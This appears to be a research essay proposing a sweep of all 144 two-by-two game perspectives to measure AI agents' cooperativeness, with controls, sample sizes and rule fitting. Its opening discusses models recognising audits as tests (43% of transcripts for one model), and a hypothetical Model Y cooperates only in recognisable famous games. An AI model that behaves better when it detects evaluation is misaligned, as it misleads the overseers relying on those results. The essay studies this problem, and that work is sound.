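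A model can notice a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses how Anthropic measured awareness of tests in its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal states during simulated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

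Even that figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. These audits didn't use 2×2 games, so their figures may not apply to such games. But a bare table of payoffs is an unusual request for an AI agent, and 144 in a row would be easy to recognise as an experiment. Neutral labels and unfamiliar payoffs make it harder for a model to repeat an answer it has read, but they don't disguise the test.

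## How a full sweep of an AI agent could be run

Existing studies contain most of the parts of a full sweep. Camilo Moore and colleagues had people make all 144 choices, *TMGBench* asked language models to solve every game, and Affonso developed neutral prompts for 25 models. The design below combines these parts, but it is a proposal, not a published protocol, and some of its numbers are judgement calls.

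### The basic test

The agent plays each of the 144 perspectives as a single round against an unnamed player. The prompt lists both players' points, from 1 to 4, for all four outcomes, and the agent chooses an action. The prompt doesn't name the game or label either action cooperative. It also gives the agent no goal, because telling the agent to maximise its own points would partly set the disposition that the sweep is supposed to measure.

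The action labels are neutral letters. Affonso drew them at random from six pairs, such as J and F or Q and X, so that a preference for one letter would average out.

The agent also sees every perspective in four layouts, with the rows in either order and the columns in either order, to show whether the order affects its choices. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, 11 of the 12 pairings of different models settled mostly or entirely on opera when they played the Battle of the Sexes without reasoning first. Opera was both player A's favourite and the first option listed, so the researchers couldn't tell which caused the result. In the sweep, an agent that always picks the first option would choose each action exactly half the time, and comparing the layouts would reveal the habit.

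Each choice takes place in a new conversation with any memory cleared, so an AI agent can play every game as if it were the first. Camilo Moore and colleagues had to arrange their games carefully because each person played them all in one session.

The agent answers ten times per layout at the settings it would have in normal use, because a single answer at the most predictable setting could mislead. In one random dilemma, Qwen2.5 72B cooperated 98% of the time when it always gave its most likely answer, but 1% with ordinary random sampling.

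The total is 144 × 4 × 10 = 5,760 choices per model. Affonso's study collected about 33,000 decisions per model on average, so the basic sweep is fairly small.

### How precise the results would be

Each perspective has 40 choices. If they are independent, the standard error of the share of choices that go to a given action is √(p(1 − p)/40), where p is the true share. The standard error is largest when p is 0.5, at 0.079, and falls to 0.047 when p is 0.9.

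The 40 choices may not be independent if the model gives the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt. The ten repeats then add almost nothing, and the 40 choices are worth only about four for estimating how the model would respond to other wordings, so the standard error could be as high as 0.25. Varying the letters between repeats helps, but a researcher should still report how much the answers vary within and between layouts.

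Forty choices per perspective are enough to separate a model that usually cooperates in a game from one that usually defects, but too few to detect small differences between neighbouring games. The standard error of a difference between two perspectives could reach 0.11, so the sweep would often miss a difference of 20 percentage points. Reducing that error to 0.025 would take 800 choices per perspective, or 115,200 in all. Averages over groups of games are much more precise, with a standard error of at most 0.028 for a group of eight perspectives.

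### Four controls

The choices alone leave several explanations open, so the sweep includes four controls.

| Part | Answers per perspective | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 40 | 5,760 |
| Solving question | 4 | 576 |
| Stated belief | 4 | 576 |
| Second payoff scale | 40 | 5,760 |
| Story version | 20 | 2,880 |
| **All parts** | **108** | **15,552** |

The solving question helps distinguish misreading a game from choosing not to cooperate in it. In a separate conversation, the agent names every outcome where neither player would gain by changing only their own move, and says whether both players would prefer some other outcome. This wording avoids *TMGBench*'s ambiguous request for the "most possible" outcomes. The agent must have the same opportunity to reason as in the basic test. If it answers incorrectly for a perspective more than once in four attempts, its choices from that perspective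 are weak evidence about its values.

The agent estimates the probability, p, that the other player will choose a given action, which helps the researcher separate the agent's concern for the other player from its expectations about them. In the Stag Hunt, where p is the probability that the other player hunts the stag, an agent should hunt it too if θ, its weight on the other player's payoff, exceeds (1 − 2p)/(1 + 2p). An agent that puts p at 0.25 needs a θ above a third, while a selfish agent that puts p at 0.75 will hunt the stag. However, agents don't always act on the beliefs they state, as GPT-4's failure to take turns showed. To check for this, the researcher could repeat some games after telling the agent that the other player will choose by tossing a coin.

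The second payoff scale tests whether the agent is responding to the incentives or to the particular numbers. Doubling each payoff and adding 1 turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 3, 5, 7 and 9 but leaves every threshold for θ unchanged. If the agent's preferred action changes, the numbers themselves are influencing its choice.

Adding a payoff scale with unequal steps could measure θ more finely. With payoffs of 1, 2, 4 and 8, an agent that expects random play has thresholds at ±0.33, ±0.56, ±0.6, ±1, ±1.67, ±1.8 and ±3. Together with the original thresholds, these divide agents into 20 ranges of θ instead of eight. Running this scale would add another 5,760 choices.

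The story version tests whether behaviour in a bare payoff table carries over to a more realistic decision. Each perspective needs several stories, because a single plot could itself affect the model's choice. *TMGBench* has five stories per game, so four answers to each would give 20 answers per perspective. Its stories would need rewriting, because they have the model predict what two characters will do rather than act as one of them. They would also need checking, because the published example contains a payoff error.

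### Fitting rules and predicting choices

The analysis tests whether a rule that fits an agent's choices in some games also predicts its choices in others.

1. Divide the 78 games into six groups of 13, each with 2 symmetric and 11 asymmetric games. Each group then has 24 perspectives. Keep both sides of an asymmetric game together, because they share the same payoffs.
2. Fit each candidate rule to five of the groups. The candidates are level-1 play, with and without risk aversion, the two versions of the near-equal split, maximising the sum, and a fixed θ. Each rule also has an error rate, which is how often the agent departs from it by mistake.
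3. Predict the choices in the sixth group, then repeat until every group has been the one left out.
4. Compare the rules by the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares.
5. Fit the rules again using only the famous games, and predict all the others.

The measure in step 4 affects which rule fits best. In Camilo Moore and colleagues' experiment, risk-averse level-1 play was best at predicting the most common choice, but ordinary level-1 play had the smallest squared error, probably because the risk-averse rule predicts that everyone will take the cautious action when the totals tie, while people split between the two actions. Squared error is better for an AI agent because it uses the whole choice rate. Even a perfect rule would have a squared error of up to 0.00625 from sampling alone.

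The rule that best fits an agent's choices can still predict them poorly. Camilo Moore and colleagues classified a person as choosing randomly unless the best rule predicted significantly more than half of that person's choices, and the same check would work for an AI agent.

The near-equal split and maximising the sum recommend different actions in only eight perspectives, so they need a direct comparison. The basic test provides 320 choices in those perspectives, which is plenty if the agent follows either rule fairly reliably.

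### Two invented models

Suppose two models each cooperate 90% of the time in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Model X has a θ of 0.75. Model Y cooperates in these two games but follows selfish level-1 play everywhere else, choosing at random when its own payoff totals tie. Both choose as if the other player moves at random, and both choose the wrong action 10% of the time.

To compare the models' choices across games, we call an action *generous* if it gives the other player the larger total payoff. Such an action exists in 96 perspectives, and the table shows how often each model chooses it.

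| Perspectives | Number | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Others where θ must exceed 0.5 | 7 | 90% | 10% |
| Others where θ must exceed 0 | 31 | 90% | 50% |
| Generous action also best for oneself | 32 | 90% | 90% |
| θ must exceed 1 or 2 | 24 | 10% | 10% |
| **All with a generous action** | **96** | **70%** | **51%** |

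A researcher would conclude from the two famous games that both models have a θ above 0.5. A θ in that range predicts a definite action in 102 other perspectives, and these predictions match 90% of Model X's choices and 72% of Model Y's.

A selfish agent would also match the predictions in 64 of the 102 perspectives, so a score of 72% does not necessarily indicate partial success. In the other 38, the predictions match 90% of Model X's choices and only 43% of Model Y's. The clearest evidence comes from the seven perspectives in the third row, all from asymmetric games. In these, Model X is generous 90% of the time and Model Y 10%.

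Level-1 play predicts Model Y's choices in every game except the two famous ones, so the model has a stable selfish disposition with two exceptions. The larger models in the *Cooperative-Override* study showed a partly similar pattern, but theirs depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In a sweep with neutral labels, a model like Y would have to recognise the famous games from their payoffs.

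### Splitting the variation

With results from several models, a researcher can also estimate how much of the variation in generous choices comes from the models and how much from the games. Each rate is the sum of four parts: the overall average, the model's usual difference from it, the perspective's usual difference from it, and the remainder, called the *interaction*. The interaction is large when models differ more in some games than in others.

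Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. But Affonso compared models by their overall cooperation rates, so the analysis doesn't show how much the differences between models depend on the game.

The next table splits the variation for the invented models. The second row replaces Model Y with a model that follows level-1 play in every game, including the famous ones.

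| Models compared | Due to model | Due to perspective | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 7% | 80% | 13% |
| X and a consistently selfish model | 8% | 78% | 14% |

The two rows are almost identical, although only the first includes a model that treats the famous games as exceptions. Most of the variation comes from the perspectives because all the models respond to payoffs. Two models with different but fixed values of θ will disagree in some games and agree in others, so the interaction isn't a sign of inconsistency.

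The split is therefore more useful after subtracting what each model's best rule predicts. For Model X and the selfish model, only sampling error would remain. Model Y would still show more cooperation than its best rule predicts, by 80 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 40 in the Stag Hunt. Real data would also need a correction for sampling error, because random variation in the rates would otherwise look like interaction.

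### How to weight the games

A single score for the sweep depends on how much each game counts. Weighting every game equally treats them as equally important. But in 80 of the 144 perspectives, a selfish agent and a very generous one have no reason to choose differently, either because the generous action is also best for the agent or because θ makes no difference. These perspectives are still useful for detecting spite, carelessness and misreading, but including them in an average makes agents look more alike.

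The gap between the two invented models depends on the weights. Giving equal weight to games instead of perspectives barely changes the rates of generous choices, which become 71% for Model X and 52% for Model Y. If the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt together count for half of the score, the rates become 80% and 70%. If only those two games count, both rates are 90%.

The ideal weights would reflect how often an agent meets each game in use and how much harm a failure would do there. Nobody has measured how often agents meet each of the 78 games. Until someone does, it would be better to publish the rates for each group of perspectives, as in the table above, so that readers can apply their own weights. Estimating θ avoids part of the problem, because perspectives where θ makes no difference don't affect the estimate.

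### Whether a smaller set would do

Classifying games by best replies would reduce the set furthest. Marris and colleagues describe 15 classes, only four of which have no indifference between a player's actions. In the first, both players have a dominant action. In the second, only one player does. In the third and fourth, neither does, and the games have two pure-strategy equilibria and none, respectively. Drawing games evenly from their map of strategic differences gives these classes probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, which are also their shares of the 144 perspectives.

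Marris and colleagues recommend sampling from this map to test programs that find equilibria. The map works poorly for testing cooperation because it removes the effect of one player's action on the other's payoff, which a generous player cares about even though a selfish one can ignore it.

Four symmetric games illustrate what is lost. For each one, the table lists how much a player gains by taking the dominant action and how that changes the other player's total.

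| Game | Own gain if the other plays A | Own gain if the other plays B | Effect on the other's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Concord | 1 | 1 | +4 |
| Harmony | 2 | 2 | +2 |

Marris and colleagues' method does not use the last column and rescales the gains, so all four games become the same game. For an agent that expects random play, each of the four games has a different threshold for θ, from −2 in Harmony to 2 in Deadlock. Picking one game from each class could therefore leave out the Prisoner's Dilemma or include it as the only game in which both players have a dominant action.

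The 48 random games in the *Cooperative-Override* study are a better starting point. Six of them are dilemmas, whereas random ranks would produce an average of one in 144. In the pilot by Camilo Moore and colleagues, each person made 44 choices, with extra games that had two equilibria or none, and the sequences together covered every pair of neighbouring games. That spreads the work across many people, but a single AI agent would have to play all the sequences to complete the set.

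A smaller set for measuring θ could have 48 perspectives:

- all 32 with a threshold of 0.5, 1 or 2
- the 4 not already included where the near-equal split and the largest sum require different actions
- 12 controls, including Harmony, Concord, the Stag Hunt, Chicken and at least one perspective with a threshold of −1

This would take 1,920 choices at 40 per perspective. With the full budget of 5,760, each perspective would have 120 choices, and the largest standard error would fall from 0.079 to 0.046.

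The smaller set can test only the rules its designers had in mind. For example, GPT-4o-mini's tendency to check only one player's incentives became visible because *TMGBench* covered every game and its mirror image. Running the full sweep on a new kind of agent and using the smaller set to retest later versions would make sense. Affonso's results suggest that retesting is necessary, since cooperation rates changed greatly between model generations from the same developer.

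### Repeated play

Many AI agents will deal with the same partner more than once, and a single round leaves out reciprocity, forgiveness and turn-taking. Single rounds should still come first, because repeated play gives selfish agents a reason to cooperate. A researcher who already has an estimate of θ from single rounds can see how much cooperation repetition adds.

The number of choices rises quickly. Ten rounds in each perspective, with 40 runs, would take 57,600 choices for each scripted partner. If ten models all played one another, even one run per layout would take 518,400 choices. Rounds within a run influence each other, so ten rounds of steady cooperation don't count as ten independent observations. Affonso ran the more capable models only once for each combination of game and opponent, which made the estimates for individual models less precise.

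Scripted partners are also harder to design for the full set. Affonso used 13 scripts in the Prisoner's Dilemma but had only three that could be used in any game. In most of the 78 games, even tit-for-tat would need a target outcome, such as the near-equal split, and the agent might reasonably prefer a different one.

A smaller extension would cover the 16 games where repetition is likely to reveal most about cooperation. In ten of them, both players prefer some other outcome to an equilibrium. In the other six, they disagree about which of two equilibria is better. These games have 25 perspectives, so testing with each scripted partner would require 10,000 choices.

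The results should include both players' payoffs as well as their actions. The welfare and fairness measures that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used would give credit for taking turns. Measuring only how close play comes to an equilibrium can hide exploitation. In Matching Pennies, pairs of larger models in the *Cooperative-Override* study chose each action about half the time, as the equilibrium requires, but they alternated predictably. In some of these pairings, one player gained up to 64 points over 50 rounds.
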